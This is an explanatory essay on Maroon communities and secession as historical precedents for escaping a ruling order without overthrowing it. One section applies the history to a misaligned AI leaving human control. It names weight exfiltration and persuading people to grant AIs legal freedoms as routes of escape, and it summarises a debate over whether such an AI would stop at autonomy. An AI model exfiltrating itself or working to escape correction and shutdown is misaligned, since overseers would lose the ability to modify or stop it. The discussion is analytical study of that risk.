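# Maroon communities and secession as precedents for escape without overthrow

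## What does it mean to escape a ruling order without overthrowing it?

In March 1739 the British colony of Jamaica made peace with Captain Cudjoe, whose followers had escaped slavery and fought the colony for years. The treaty placed them for ever "in a perfect state of freedom and liberty" (transcription by UNB Libraries). It left slavery in force on the plantations around them, and Cudjoe promised to return future runaways.

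Cudjoe's followers were Maroons. The term refers to people who escaped slavery in the Americas and lived in their own communities, and to their descendants. It comes from the Spanish *cimarrón*. According to Cultural Survival's *Maroons In The Americas*, that word first referred to cattle that had taken to the hills of Hispaniola, then to Indigenous captives who fled the Spaniards there, and by the end of the 1530s to African runaways. Marronage is the act of escaping from slavery. French commentators distinguished two kinds early on, according to *Maroon Societies in the Caribbean*. *Petit marronage* was short-term flight by small numbers of people, and *grand marronage* was permanent flight, often into a community of escapees.

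Slaveholders punished lasting escape far more severely than brief absence. Planters generally tolerated a man or woman who slipped off to see a friend or lover on the next plantation and came back. But the laws of most slaveholding colonies prescribed amputation, castration and death by torture for long absences and repeat escapes. The difference makes sense from the planter's side, because a truant was still a worker, whereas a settlement in the forest took labor away for good, raided the plantations for guns and tools, and gave those still enslaved somewhere to run.

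A Maroon community is a lasting, self-governing settlement of people who escaped slavery and their descendants. Cultural Survival describes a range from tiny bands that survived less than a year to states with thousands of members that lasted for generations. Colonial forces crushed many of them, but colonists also offered treaties in at least eleven parts of the Americas, from Mexico to Brazil, so Jamaica's treaty was not an isolated case.

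The dominant power is the state, colony or (in the case of AI) species whose rule a weaker group tries to escape. Autonomy means running one's own affairs, with or without full legal independence. Cudjoe's people had limited autonomy, since their captain could punish most crimes among them but had to bring capital cases before a colonial magistrate. Secession goes further than autonomy, because a territory and its people withdraw from a state to form a separate one. A de facto state is a territory that has withdrawn in this way and governs itself for years without general international recognition. Overthrow means replacing the dominant power's rule over everyone, not only over oneself.

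### The order the Maroons left

Plantation slavery in the Americas depended on captive Africans, whom Europeans bought, shipped across the Atlantic and held as property, along with their children, to grow crops for export. In Jamaica the main crop was sugar. Burnard, Panza and Williamson (2017), in *The Social Implications of Sugar*, estimate that enslaved people made up over 90 percent of the island's population around 1774.

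Slave labor killed people faster than they could have children. Sheridan (1983) calculated that in the first quarter of the eighteenth century Jamaica's enslaved population would have shrunk by about 3.6 percent a year without new arrivals. Planters made up the loss by buying more captives. The historian de Groot connects this constant supply of newly enslaved people with the spread of marronage and Maroon societies.

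Burnard and colleagues also estimated that enslaved people on Jamaica's rural estates got back about 29 percent of the value of their work in food, clothing, shelter and medicine. The figure for the American South was 52 to 61 percent. The richest tenth of Jamaicans took about 65 percent of all income, and inequality was the highest that economic historians have documented for any pre-industrial economy. Most island-wide taxes went to security and colonial officers' pay.

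Burnard and Garrigus argue in *The Horrible Lesson White Colonists Learned When Slaves Rebelled in Jamaica* that planters, who were far outnumbered by the people they owned, thought themselves safe only as long as they had absolute power over them. This helps explain why a Maroon town alarmed planters out of proportion to its size. The Maroons were few, but they lived beside a huge enslaved population with every reason to join them. It mattered a great deal to the colony whether the Maroons wanted to be left alone or to bring down the plantations, and whether they would take in newcomers.

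Escaping a ruling order without overthrowing it can even strengthen it. The historian Trevor Burnard dates Jamaica's transformation into a prosperous "security State" from the treaty of 1739, according to the Jamaica Observer's (2023) summary of one of his books. This is a secondhand account of one scholar's judgment, and the treaty may not have caused the prosperity. Still, it is a reason not to assume that escape without overthrow has no effect on those who stay behind.

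### Exit, voice and a scale of aims

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for this kind of choice. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), he distinguished exit, which means leaving a firm, organization or country that has gone wrong, from voice, which means staying and trying to change it through complaint, protest or voting. Hirschman quotes the political scientist Louis Hartz on the difference between fleeing a social order and destroying it. For Hartz, flight is an external act that people can complete, while revolution against one's own society is also an inner struggle and "goes on in a sense forever".

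Hartz was writing about the Europeans who settled North America. They left the kings and churches of Europe in place, but he mentions in passing that they destroyed Indigenous peoples where they landed. A group can leave its old rulers untouched and still ruin other people. Anyone who claims that exit is peaceful has to say where the leavers go and who already lives there.

Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, applied the idea to politics. He began with small societies that have no state, such as the Nambikuara of central Brazil, where families who disliked a chief simply joined another band. This kind of exit settles quarrels easily and keeps any large authority from forming, but it requires spare land. Hirschman noted that other scholars had used the same condition to explain slavery. Where land is plentiful, workers can leave, so those who want their labor have a motive to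 hold them by force. Jamaica fits both accounts fairly well, with coerced labor on the plains and room for fugitives in the hills.

Secession counts as exit in this scheme, although Hirschman mostly confined himself to cases in which people physically move. He borrows a phrase from the political scientist Samuel Finer to describe European states of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries as "obsessed by the demon of exit", where exit meant territorial autonomy or secession. Hirschman himself argues that a state cannot survive if citizens can leave with almost no difficulty and routinely do so whenever they are dissatisfied.

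States do not always resist, however. In the nineteenth century European governments let millions emigrate, partly because emigration removed radicals who might have made trouble at home. Governments' attitudes changed when departures began to hurt them. Ireland, losing people to Britain at the highest rate in a century, adopted a national economic plan in 1958 to give them reasons to stay. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961. On this account, the dominant power's response depends heavily on what it loses when people leave, and a plantation colony stood to lose the forced labor it depended on and valued most.

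Hirschman's terms, exit and voice, need some adjustment before they fit slavery. The people who leave in his account are typically customers or citizens, who chose to join or at least count as members. An enslaved person had not chosen to join, and the ruling order did not recognize her as a member. Planters' law treated her exit through marronage as the theft of her owner's property. She could hardly use voice either.

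With that allowance, the different aims fall along one scale, according to how much of the dominant power's rule a group wants to end.

| Aim | What the group seeks | Whom the dominant power still rules | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary flight | A respite, followed by return | Everyone, the runaway included | A visit to a partner on the next plantation |
| Permanent flight | A life out of reach, with nobody's permission | Everyone it can catch | A Maroon community before any treaty |
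| Negotiated autonomy | Self-rule that the dominant power accepts | Everyone else, and the group itself in some matters | Cudjoe's people after 1739 |
| Secession | A separate state | The people of its remaining territory | The thirteen American colonies leaving the British Empire |
| Overthrow | Rule over everyone | Nobody | The end of planter rule in the revolution that created Haiti |

The last two rows depend on whose rule one has in mind. When Haiti became independent, France lost a colony but the French state survived, while the colony's planters lost their entire social order.

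Placing a real group on the scale is also harder than it looks in the table, because a treaty records what people settled for, which may not be what they wanted. In *Freedom as Marronage as Anti-capitalism*, an essay for the African American Intellectual History Society, Patrick Nichols reports a conversation with Michael Grizzle, a present-day Maroon chief in Jamaica. Grizzle holds that his ancestors rejected all of Western civilization, including capitalism. But the 1739 treaty guaranteed Cudjoe's people the right to grow cash crops and sell them to the colonists. Nichols leaves open how far the treaty's articles reflected the motives of those who signed. That question remains unsettled after nearly three centuries, which suggests how hard it is for an outsider to judge whether a neighbor's aims are limited.

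### An AI that leaves human control

Developers train an AI system by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the system behaves as they want. A system that behaves well in training may still not have learned the goals its developers intended. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from the intended ones, even if it doesn't hate humans. A common example is an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips and which is indifferent to nearly everything else.

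Such an AI would have left its developers' control if they could no longer modify it or shut it down. The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes two routes. The AI might copy its weights out of the data center and run itself on other machines, which researchers call exfiltration. Or it might persuade people to grant it legal freedoms, such as the right to own property and make contracts. Exfiltration resembles flight, while gaining legal freedoms by persuasion resembles negotiated autonomy.

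Disempowerment, unlike escape, is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. An AI could escape from the company that built it while people went on choosing governments, commanding armies and running economies much as before. The developer would suffer a real loss, and the escaped system might do serious harm, but humanity would still be able to respond. People could also lose control of their future without any AI escaping, by handing over too many decisions to systems that seem obedient.

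Could an AI that wanted autonomy, but had no wish to rule over humans, live outside human control while humanity kept the power to shape its own future?

*Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that AI agents with goals of their own will probably appear before any AI is strong enough to seize the world by force. Until then, humans can alter such an agent or switch it off, so its position is desperate from its own point of view. Since revolution would fail, its best remaining option is some form of freedom. On this reasoning, the agent would seek escape rather than overthrow because of its circumstances, not because of good character.

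If weakness keeps the aim limited, growing strength could remove the limit. A commenter on the essay makes a related point with the paperclip example. An AI that is allowed to own property can make more paperclips than one that isn't, but an AI that owns property and can also get away with starting a pandemic might make even more. The goal itself gives the AI no reason to stop at autonomy. The essay's defender replies that people with very different wants live together peacefully all the time, because laws and markets make cooperation more rewarding than crime, and that an AI of roughly human ability would face similar incentives. The commenter doubts that human experience applies to AIs, because most people also have a strong inner drive to fit in with those around them, which an AI may lack.

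Both sides are arguing about what a weaker party does when it wants to leave but cannot win outright, and how the stronger party should respond. Maroons and secessionists faced versions of that situation, with real stakes and known outcomes. France could survive losing Haiti, but humanity has no second territory to fall back on, so its position is closer to the planters' than to the French government's.

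### The limits of the slavery analogy

The comparison covers only the strategic position of a weaker party that wants to leave and a stronger one that must fight it, tolerate it or bargain with it. It makes no claim about the moral standing of AIs. The Maroons were human beings whom others held as property, and their right to freedom did not depend on how well they fought or what they could offer in a treaty. Whether any AI has interests that could ground a similar right is an open question, and the strategic argument does not depend on the answer. *Consider granting AIs freedom* also separates the strategic argument from the moral one. It bases its main case on benefits to humans, though it describes an ethical case as persuasive too.

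Keeping them apart takes some effort because readers already take a side in the history. Hardly anyone today reads about Jamaica hoping that the planters will win. When the comparison puts humanity in the planters' place, readers' sympathy for the Maroons extends to the AI, and keeping control of it begins to look like tyranny before anyone has argued that it is. The comparison can also demean people who suffered slavery by likening them to machines.

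The computer scientist Joanna Bryson ran into this trouble with a talk and book chapter titled "Robots Should Be Slaves". She argued that people will inevitably own the robots they manufacture, so they should not build robots to which they would owe anything. She assumed everyone agrees that humans cannot be slaves, and thought the title plainly implied that robots are not human. Bryson later concluded that one cannot use the word "slave" without invoking its human history, and she dropped the line from her talks but kept the thesis. In a 2016 update she still agreed that nobody should own a being with moral claims, and concluded that engineers should therefore avoid making one.

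## How did maroon communities survive against stronger powers?

In March 1734, five years before Cudjoe's treaty, Jamaica's Council and Assembly wrote to London for help. They said that without aid they would have to abandon the country or become the rebels' victims. They counted no more than 8,000 white inhabitants, against more than 80,000 enslaved people and at least 2,000 Maroons, the last figure by their own admission a guess. British History Online's *America and West Indies* (1953) includes the letter.

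The colonists were asking for soldiers, so they had a motive to exaggerate. Newton (1953), in *Calendar of State Papers Colonial, America and West Indies*, notes that officials in London were quite sceptical of such appeals because they remembered how badly the colonists had treated the last regiments. Still, the colony had failed to defeat a maroon population that was about a quarter the size of its white population and had to steal or buy its gunpowder.

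### The war in Jamaica, about 1728 to 1739

Jamaica's Maroons formed two main groups. The Windward Maroons lived in the Blue Mountains in the east. Their community began with former slaves of the Spanish who fled to the mountains when England seized the island in 1655. The Leeward Maroons lived around the Cockpit Country, a region of jagged limestone in the west, and most of their founders had rebelled on one plantation, Sutton's estate, in 1690. Sivapragasam (2018), in *After the Treaties*, a doctoral thesis based largely on the Assembly's journals, concludes that Cudjoe was probably the son of that rebellion's leader and had never been a slave.

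Cudjoe ruled the Leeward communities alone. The Windward Maroons had a looser confederation with no central leader, according to Cleveland State University. Quao headed one of their villages. Another, Nanny Town, was named after Nanny, a practitioner of obeah (a Caribbean tradition of spiritual power), whom Maroons still honor for turning back British gunfire by magic.

The two sides had fought on and off since 1655, but the worst years were from about 1728 to 1739, which historians call the First Maroon War. Most of the fighting took place in the east. The Penn Museum's magazine reports that in 1730 a colonial expedition got lost in the woods, and about a quarter of its men drowned or died of sickness without meeting any Maroons. A court-martial had the captain shot. In 1732 a party under Christopher Allen marched for two weeks to Nanny Town and entered it after a day and a night of fighting.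 The colony could not keep the town, which changed hands several times.

By early 1734 the Windward Maroons held three plantations within eight miles of Port Antonio, a harbor on Jamaica's northeast coast. In January, 200 or more of them attacked a post where the colony was building a barracks. The guards drove them off, but many people enslaved nearby then joined the Maroons, as Governor Robert Hunter reported in a letter reproduced by British History Online. Colonial forces destroyed Nanny Town later that year, and WRC's *The First Maroon War* attributes Cudjoe's move farther west to the town's loss. By 1737 the legislature was complaining of large Maroon settlements in six parishes. In February 1739 a militia force under John Guthrie captured Cudjoe's town but could not reach the Maroons who had withdrawn above it, and offered peace.

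The colony's numerical advantage was less useful than it looks, because few of the men it sent against the Maroons had much to gain from defeating them. Planters had to stay at home to guard the people they enslaved, so most of the white militiamen were indentured servants, who were working off a contract and had no property to defend. A typical party in the 1730s had 50 to 200 men. Over half were armed Black men, some free and some enslaved, about a third were armed whites, and the rest were enslaved porters.

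Fresh troops from England did no better. Malaria and yellow fever killed them in large numbers, and the survivors drank heavily. On one notorious expedition, some 200 sailors and 100 soldiers turned back at the first shout of "ambush", threw away their food and medicine, drank the rum and marched home. This seems to be the expedition that the Council and Assembly described to London in 1734, in milder terms, as having retreated because of difficulties and "some other accidents".

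The forces raised against the Maroons grew over time. Under Queen Anne, who died in 1714, the Assembly authorized four standing parties, each with a captain, fourteen white men and five armed slaves, according to the act transcribed by UNB Libraries. These parties totaled 80 men, while the failed expedition with the sailors was planned for about 600.

The cost of fighting the Maroons is hard to establish. Bishton's *Articles of pacification with the Maroons of Trelawney Town* puts military spending from 1730 to 1734 at more than £100,000 but gives no source. Sivapragasam cites contemporary estimates of over £200,000 for the conflict, which makes Bishton's figure plausible but doesn't confirm it. The governor and legislature told the King in 1734 that the expense had become "almost insupportable".

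### Terrain, warning and escape

Jamaica's Maroons deliberately settled in the least accessible parts of the island. Governor Edward Trelawny told London in 1738 that "the greatest difficulty is not to beat, but to see the enemy." Soldiers marched up riverbeds because the forest was too thick, and on some routes they forded chest-deep water more than twenty times a day. The best woodsmen covered about five miles a day. By the time a party came near a Maroon village, its men were exhausted and their powder was often wet. Barbados lacked Jamaica's mountains, and runaways there found no lasting refuge.

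Rough country protects people only while they know it better than their pursuers do. In the early years of English rule in Jamaica, a Maroon leader named Juan Lubolo made terms with the English and began hunting other runaways for pay. The former Spanish governor had still hoped to win the island back, but he thought it pointless to fight on once Lubolo's men had changed sides. Lubolo later died in an ambush, probably at the hands of other Maroons or recent runaways.

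Early warning gave the Maroons time to choose between fighting and leaving. Quao's sentinels could give his village five or six hours' notice of an approaching party. The only way up was a narrow path, and his people had dug holes about four feet deep along it, with forked sticks in front to steady their guns. Elsewhere, Maroons propped up boulders and released them onto soldiers below.

A captured Maroon described a plan to defend Nanny Town. Groups of about a hundred fighters would wait along the approaches while a drummer watched from the ridge. If the attackers looked too strong, the women would burn the houses. Otherwise, the fighters would surround the attackers when the drum sounded.

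The Maroons could withstand the loss of a village more easily than the loss of its people, so it made sense to burn houses to cover an escape. In one colonial victory, they set fire to some houses, and the women and children escaped under the smoke to caves they had prepared. The men kept shooting for an hour and a half before slipping away, and the soldiers took the village without seeing a single Maroon.

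Colonial victories over the Maroons did less damage than colonists claimed. Early writers reported that the militia killed hundreds of Maroons when it captured Nanny Town, and most historians have accepted this. But Sivapragasam found that a Captain Dwarris had reported to the Assembly only six prisoners and two dead. Dwarris had little reason to understate his own success, so the lower figure is more believable.

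Holding a captured town also took many men. In December 1734 George Brooks, an officer in one such town, reported that his men had had only one dry day since leaving their last base. His porters had run off with most of his supplies, and his search parties had found no sign of the rebels. In his letter, which is in the state papers on British History Online, he asked for 100 men to defend the town and 150 more to patrol around it. That was more than the colony usually sent on a whole expedition.

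Food was harder to protect than people. Each of the two groups had several villages, so soldiers who destroyed the crops at one did not starve everyone, and the Maroons also hunted wild hogs. Cuban dog handlers who came to Jamaica in the 1790s said they had never seen woods with so much to eat. But the Maroons could not move their gardens, and smoke from cooking fires could reveal where they were. According to Maroon oral history, people ate their food raw for this reason. Decades after the treaty, Cudjoe told the planter Edward Long that by 1739 his people had been surrounded and close to famine. The colonists did not know this when they offered peace, because the Maroons had hidden so well.

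### Supplies, newcomers and discipline

The Maroons got much of what they could not grow or make from the plantations they had escaped. They raided for guns, ammunition, tools and livestock. Runaways brought weapons from plantation stores, and colonial parties left more behind when they fled.

Gunpowder was a harder problem, because it runs out. The Maroons got some of their powder by deception. They made two captured white boys write passes in the name of Colonel Needham, a major planter, then walked into Kingston as his servants and bought powder from a merchant. The Assembly passed laws against such sales, which suggests that more than one merchant was involved. Even so, the captured Maroon who revealed the scheme said that his people had 200 horns of powder but not enough shot. They often fired without any, to make the enemy think they were better armed.

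The Maroons also needed people. Runaways joined them throughout the war, and so did many of the enslaved soldiers whom the colony armed against them. Maroons hidden in the bush called out to Black soldiers by day and night, asked after wives and friends on the plantations, and invited the soldiers to join them. They sometimes spoke in African languages that white officers could not understand. They were well informed too. Once, a Maroon scolded a colonial party for arriving a day before the other party it was supposed to meet.

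Not everyone joined the Maroons freely. King's Collections' *First Maroon War* describes raiders carrying off enslaved women along with food and livestock. The 1739 treaty distinguished between people who had "fled" to the Maroons and people the Maroons had "taken", and it allowed both to return to their owners if they wished. Some of the women may have welcomed the raiders as rescuers, but colonial records are a poor source for what the women thought.

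Maroon communities also had to feed the people who joined them. When a party of Windward Maroons crossed the island to join Cudjoe, he reportedly turned them away because he feared he could not feed them. The two groups were not always so divided, however. In 1739, Guthrie's deputy met a Windward captain among Cudjoe's people who had recently brought 100 armed men. Scarce water also affected how often Cudjoe's Leeward Maroons fought. Sivapragasam argues that the drier climate of the Cockpit Country forced Cudjoe to fight selectively, while some historians have thought the Leeward Maroons less warlike than the Windward Maroons.

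Discipline helped maroon communities ration what they had. Cudjoe divided his followers into companies under captains, who trained them with lances and guns, led raids and hunts, and put the rest of the men to work with the women growing food. Cudjoe killed men who disobeyed him. The Windward villages were only loosely allied with one another, but discipline within them was strict. In Nanny Town, one headman commanded the defense, and anyone who committed a crime could be shot.

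The Maroons relied on the plantations, so they could not simply withdraw and be forgotten. They had reason to want some plantations to survive within reach, since a ruined colony would have nothing to steal or sell. But the raids and recruits that kept them going also gave the colonists reason to hunt them.

### Help from rival empires

A weaker group can also survive because its enemy has enemies. In the sixteenth century the English courted runaways from Spanish slavery. Andrew Barker looked for them in Honduras in 1576, and Robert Dudley's expedition traded with others in Trinidad. When the English took Jamaica in 1655, Bishton writes, the departing Spaniards freed the people they had enslaved and left them in the mountains to harass the invaders until Spain could return.

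By the 1730s, Jamaica's planters feared, on thin evidence, that Spanish Cuba was arming the Maroons. One planter, John Smith, reported that a Maroon leader killed in 1733 was thought to be Spanish, and that people in Cuba had heard about a battle before the government of Jamaica did. A merchant's letter of May 1734, summarized on British History Online, warned that Britain would soon lose the island because of French or Spanish help to the Maroons. Both men wanted London to send troops, and neither described a shipment of arms. But with war against Spain becoming more likely, the Maroons in Jamaica's mountains were a danger to the colony with or without foreign help.

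### Staying hidden in the Great Dismal Swamp

The Great Dismal Swamp, which once covered about 2,000 square miles of Virginia and North Carolina, is the best case for testing whether a community could avoid these wars by never being found. Native Americans took refuge there from the colonial frontier in the early 1600s, and people escaping slavery soon followed. Writers mentioned runaways in the swamp from the early 1700s, but hardly anyone looked for physical traces of them until the archaeologist Daniel Sayers began work there in the early 2000s. Archaeology's *American Refugees* describes his main site as impossible to find without an experienced guide.

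The site is a dry island of about 20 acres deep in the swamp. Smithsonian magazine's *Deep in the Swamps, Archaeologists Are Finding How Fugitive Slaves Kept Their Freedom* reports that Sayers recovered 3,604 artifacts there, nearly all so small that the whole collection would fit in a shoebox. He also found the soil outlines of seven cabins from between 1660 and 1860. He dated his finds by soil depth, the style of objects and a laboratory method that measures when grains of sand were last exposed to sunlight. Historical archaeologists seldom need that method because they usually have documents or factory-made goods to go by.

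The objects suggest that the maroons used very little from outside the swamp. Its interior has no natural stone, so they picked up tools that Native Americans had left long before and reworked them until almost nothing remained. One knife blade began as an arrowhead some 6,000 years ago. They wedged old pottery into post holes to steady their cabins. A former inhabitant known only as Charlie, interviewed later in Canada, remembered shared labor and whole families who had never seen a white man.

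Isolation varied with location. Sayers's *The diasporic world of the Great Dismal Swamp, 1630-1860* treats each island's position as a major influence on the kind of community that formed there. Maroons near the swamp's edge stole from farms and dealt with outsiders. After George Washington and his partners began digging canals in the 1760s, slave-catchers could get in more easily, but some Maroons also found work cutting shingles for timber companies that did not question them. Even the remote island yielded a little lead shot, bits of clay pipe and a chip of British gunflint from about 1790. Its people depended much less on the outside world than Cudjoe's people did, but they were not completely cut off.

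Sayers believes that thousands of Maroons may have lived in the swamp, in permanent communities that lasted for generations. There is better evidence that the communities lasted than that they held thousands of people. The cabins show that people built to stay, and the dates cover a long period. But the seven cabins are spread over as much as 200 years and may not have stood at the same time, and Sayers has excavated only about 1 percent of one island. Communities that hid this well also left little evidence of their size. Sayers identifies the inhabitants as Maroons partly because records place Maroons in the swamp and mention nobody else living there. He acknowledges that some historians remain unconvinced.

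### Did people design their societies to avoid the state?

In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James C. Scott makes a much broader argument about such places, focusing on the highlands of Southeast Asia. He calls this region Zomia. It stretches from Vietnam to northeastern India and has roughly 100 million people. Scott argues that many of its hill peoples descended from people who had fled lowland states to escape taxes, forced labor, war and slavery, and that they kept their way of life partly because it made them hard to govern. Lowlanders have often regarded them instead as primitive tribes whom civilization had not yet reached.

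According to Scott, premodern rulers wanted many people living close together and growing a grain such as rice, which ripened at a known time and was easy to count and carry off. People who wanted to avoid these rulers settled in steep or swampy country where armies moved slowly. They grew roots such as cassava, which can stay in the ground long after it is ripe, so a tax collector or soldier would have to dig it up. They lived in small groups that could split up and move, often without strong chiefs whom a state could capture or bribe. Scott suggests that some may even have given up writing. He includes maroon communities among his parallels from other parts of the world.

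The historian Victor Lieberman (2010), in *A Zone of Refuge in Southeast Asia?*, objected that people in the interior of Borneo had many of the same customs as the hill peoples Scott described, but no powerful state nearby to escape. If so, mountains, forests and poor soil might explain those customs, rather than a plan to avoid taxes. Lieberman also thought that Scott had neglected evidence in lowland languages such as Burmese. Tom Brass (2012) argued that Scott romanticized the hills. In Brass's view, people often went there because others had pushed them off better land, and the state could still reach them there.

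Part of Lieberman's objection does not apply to Maroons, because nobody doubts that they fled or what they fled from. Whether they chose their crops and forms of government for the same reason is less clear. The Windward Maroons' loose confederation fits Scott's account quite well, but Cudjoe's strict personal rule does not, and his people held out just as long. Brass's point applies more directly to Jamaica, where soldiers reached Maroon villages and destroyed their crops, and the Maroons endured hunger and constant danger to stay free. Scott himself limits his argument to the period before about 1950, after which roads, aircraft and modern communications let states reach almost anywhere.

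### Conditions for survival

The cases of Jamaica and the swamp suggest that the following conditions helped maroon communities survive. The first three mattered in both places, while the others mattered most to communities that had to fight.

- **Difficult country.** Pursuers had to find it costly to enter, and the Maroons had to know it better than they did.
- **Secure food.** People needed enough to eat after losing a village or a harvest.
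- **Outside goods.** Even isolated communities used some, and those at war needed a steady supply of weapons and powder.
- **Warning and a way out.** Lookouts and prepared refuges allowed people to abandon a village without being caught.
- **New members.** Newcomers replaced losses, as long as the community could feed them.
- **Internal order.** Someone had to organize defense, share out work and decide when to fight.
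- **A distracted or overstretched enemy.** Jamaica's planters could not send everyone into the mountains while they feared revolt at home and invasion from abroad.

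## What did the Jamaican treaties of 1739 and 1740 exchange?

Colonial forces took Cudjoe's town on 17 February 1739, stayed about two hours and burned it. Governor Trelawny had told Lieutenant Francis Sadler to leave a garrison there if he thought it wise. Sadler replied that his whole force could not defend a barrack there unless it was built of stone, and that the Maroons could easily cut off supplies from the coast. The next day Sadler and his commander, John Guthrie, went out unarmed, met Cudjoe halfway and agreed on the outline of a peace. Both officers' letters are in the state papers on British History Online.

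By their account, Cudjoe offered to return future runaways and to help fight the Spanish or any other foreign enemy. In exchange he wanted possession of the place where his people lived, freedom from slavery, an end to the expeditions against them, and trade with the colonists. The two sides signed a treaty on roughly these terms on 1 March.

### Why each side wanted peace

Trelawny told London on 5 March that everyone with experience of the fighting thought it impossible to defeat the Maroons by force. A few of them could hold off fifty times their number, he wrote, and most of their guns had probably come from the parties sent against them. He had believed for some time that the colony needed a treaty, but he thought it dangerous to propose one and was glad that the Maroons had asked first.

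The Maroons probably did not ask for peace first. On 17 February Guthrie complained that he could not persuade Cudjoe to send anyone to talk, which suggests that Guthrie was the one seeking talks. Sivapragasam, who quotes this report, concludes that the colony made the first offer and that planters were too embarrassed to admit it. If the colony had openly asked for peace, it would also have shown the people enslaved on the plantations that it could not win, which may be the danger Trelawny had in mind.

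The war was expensive as well as futile. The National Library of Jamaica's *The Jamaican Maroons* quotes an estimate that the Assembly passed 44 acts and spent £240,000 over forty years trying to suppress the Maroons. Trelawny was at least as interested in land as in the expense. Fear of raids had driven settlers off their plantations and kept good land empty, and he asked London for a third or a quarter of what Parliament had given the new colony of Georgia, to bring in newcomers. Peace with Cudjoe would also leave the Windward Maroons to face the colony alone. Officials had worried for years that the two groups might unite.

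Fear of Spain mattered too, as Trelawny was preparing for a war that he expected but that had not yet begun. Britain and Spain had signed a convention in January 1739 to settle their disputes, but it collapsed when Spain failed to pay £95,000 by late May. London ordered the seizure of Spanish ships on 15 June, according to the papers for that month on British History Online. Quao signed the Windward treaty eight days later, before the order could have crossed the Atlantic. Britain did not declare war until 19 October, according to British History Online.

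Cudjoe's later account of near famine fits what Guthrie wrote at the time. Guthrie's men had camped on the town's provision grounds and found plenty of food there, so the Maroons may have been going hungry partly because soldiers were occupying their fields. A treaty could also end their owners' claims, which the Maroons could not do by fighting. Under colonial law, most of them were still somebody's property and stayed free only as long as nobody caught them.

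### The fifteen articles

The treaty is dated "March 1st, 1738-9". Clerks wrote both years because Britain's legal year then began on 25 March, so 1 March 1739 in modern calendars was still in 1738. The Assembly confirmed the treaty by an act of 12 May 1739, the date given in A Parcel of Ribbons' *Maroon War Settlement 1739*. UNB Libraries has the full text of both.

Article 1 ended hostilities for ever, and Article 2 freed Cudjoe, his captains and his men, except those who had fled to the Maroons, or whom the Maroons had taken, within the previous two years. These people could return to their owners with a full pardon if they were willing, and otherwise they would stay under Cudjoe's command. This was a victory for Cudjoe, because Trelawny had at first agreed to free him and those born in the woods, but not people who had run away from masters. Cudjoe held out, and the governor's Council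 told Guthrie and Sadler to get the best terms they could. Article 10 was stricter and required anyone whom Cudjoe's people had taken since Guthrie's expedition began to go back at once.

Articles 3 to 5 dealt with land and livelihood. The Maroons received 1,500 acres for ever. They could grow coffee, cocoa, ginger, tobacco and cotton (sugar was not listed), raise livestock, and sell the produce to colonists with a magistrate's licence. They had to live together in Cudjoe's town, which the colonists had renamed Trelawny Town, but could hunt anywhere except within three miles of a settlement or livestock pen. If they met other hunters, the two parties would split the hogs equally.

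Article 12 let Cudjoe punish crimes among his own people with any penalty short of death. Article 8 gave the colony's courts the final decision in disputes with whites. A Maroon injured by a white man had to apply to an officer or magistrate, and a Maroon who injured a white person had to surrender to the same authorities.

The military articles turned the Maroons into allies of the colony. Under Article 6 they had to "take, kill, suppress, or destroy" all rebels on the island who did not accept the same terms. Article 7 required them to fight foreign invaders under the governor's orders. Article 13 required them to clear and maintain large roads from Trelawny Town to two neighboring parishes, and to a third if possible. These roads would open up the rough terrain that had protected the Maroons better than anything else.

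Article 9 required Cudjoe to send future runaways straight back to the chief magistrate of the nearest parish, for a reward that the Assembly later set at ten shillings per runaway.

Under Article 14, two white men would live with Cudjoe "to maintain a friendly correspondence" with the colonists. The confirming act paid for four, at £200 a year each, and their job was to receive the governor's orders and pass them on. Article 11 required Cudjoe to visit the governor every year if asked. Article 15 made him commander for life, followed in order by four of his captains: his brothers Accompong and Johnny, then Cuffee and Quaco. Cudjoe ceded to the governor the choice of every commander after them.

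The act also protected the Maroons from their former owners. Anyone who seized one of them as property faced a £500 penalty, half of which went to the informer. But this protection lasted only until the Maroons committed "a manifest breach" of the treaty, and the act did not specify who would decide whether they had.

### The dispute over acreage

Maroons in Accompong, a second Leeward town, say that the British promised Cudjoe 15,000 acres (about 23 square miles) aloud but wrote down 1,500 (a little over two square miles), taking advantage of his inability to read. Anna Kasafi Perkins sets out the claim in the Jamaica Observer.

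The copy that Trelawny sent to London on 30 March 1739 already reads 1,500 acres, so the printers of the later law did not shrink the figure. The copy does not establish what Guthrie told Cudjoe at the camp, and there is no neutral witness to that conversation. The treaty granted land only to Trelawny Town, not to Accompong. Perkins reports that the Assembly gave Accompong 1,000 acres in the 1750s, after a quarrel with neighboring plantations, and that a survey in 1868 measured the tract at 1,200 acres.

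### Quao's treaty and Nanny's land

The Windward Maroons got worse terms. Cudjoe had made peace and promised to fight all remaining rebels, so the Windward Maroons faced his men as well as the colony's. The text of Quao's treaty at UNB Libraries has fourteen articles and describes him as having "surrendered".

| Matter | Cudjoe's treaty | Quao's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Granted "for ever" | No article grants it, though the confirming act barred claims of ownership |
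| People who had recently joined | Those of the last two years could stay or return | Those of the last three years had to return |
| Land | 1,500 acres | "A certain quantity" |
| Sugar | Not among the permitted crops | Forbidden, except to feed hogs |
| Hogs disputed with other hunters | Split equally | Left to the colonists |
| Selling produce | Licence from a magistrate | Ticket from a white resident of the town |
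| White residents | Two | Four |
| Trials for capital crimes | As for other free Black people | As for other Black people, with no mention of freedom |

Quao did gain a promise of white reinforcements if a stronger band of rebels attacked him. But the printed act places several of the hardest terms after the signatures, so it is unclear whether he had agreed to them. They included the return of everyone who had joined within three years, death for any Maroon who enticed a slave away from a plantation, and white commanders for Maroon companies. The Assembly clearly thought these terms binding, since in April 1740 it called his treaty more advantageous than Cudjoe's because of the people he had to return.

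The treaty is dated 23 June 1739, which is the best evidence of when it was signed. The National Library of Jamaica gives 23 December, but it also puts the signing four months after Cudjoe's, which fits June. Sivapragasam gives 1740.

Nanny's people received land separately, through a patent (a royal grant of land). According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2023), the patent was entered on 20 April 1741 and gave Nanny, the people living with her and their heirs 500 acres in the parish of Portland. The National Library of Jamaica attributes the grant to a split among the Windward Maroons and calls it a further treaty, although it was not a peace agreement.

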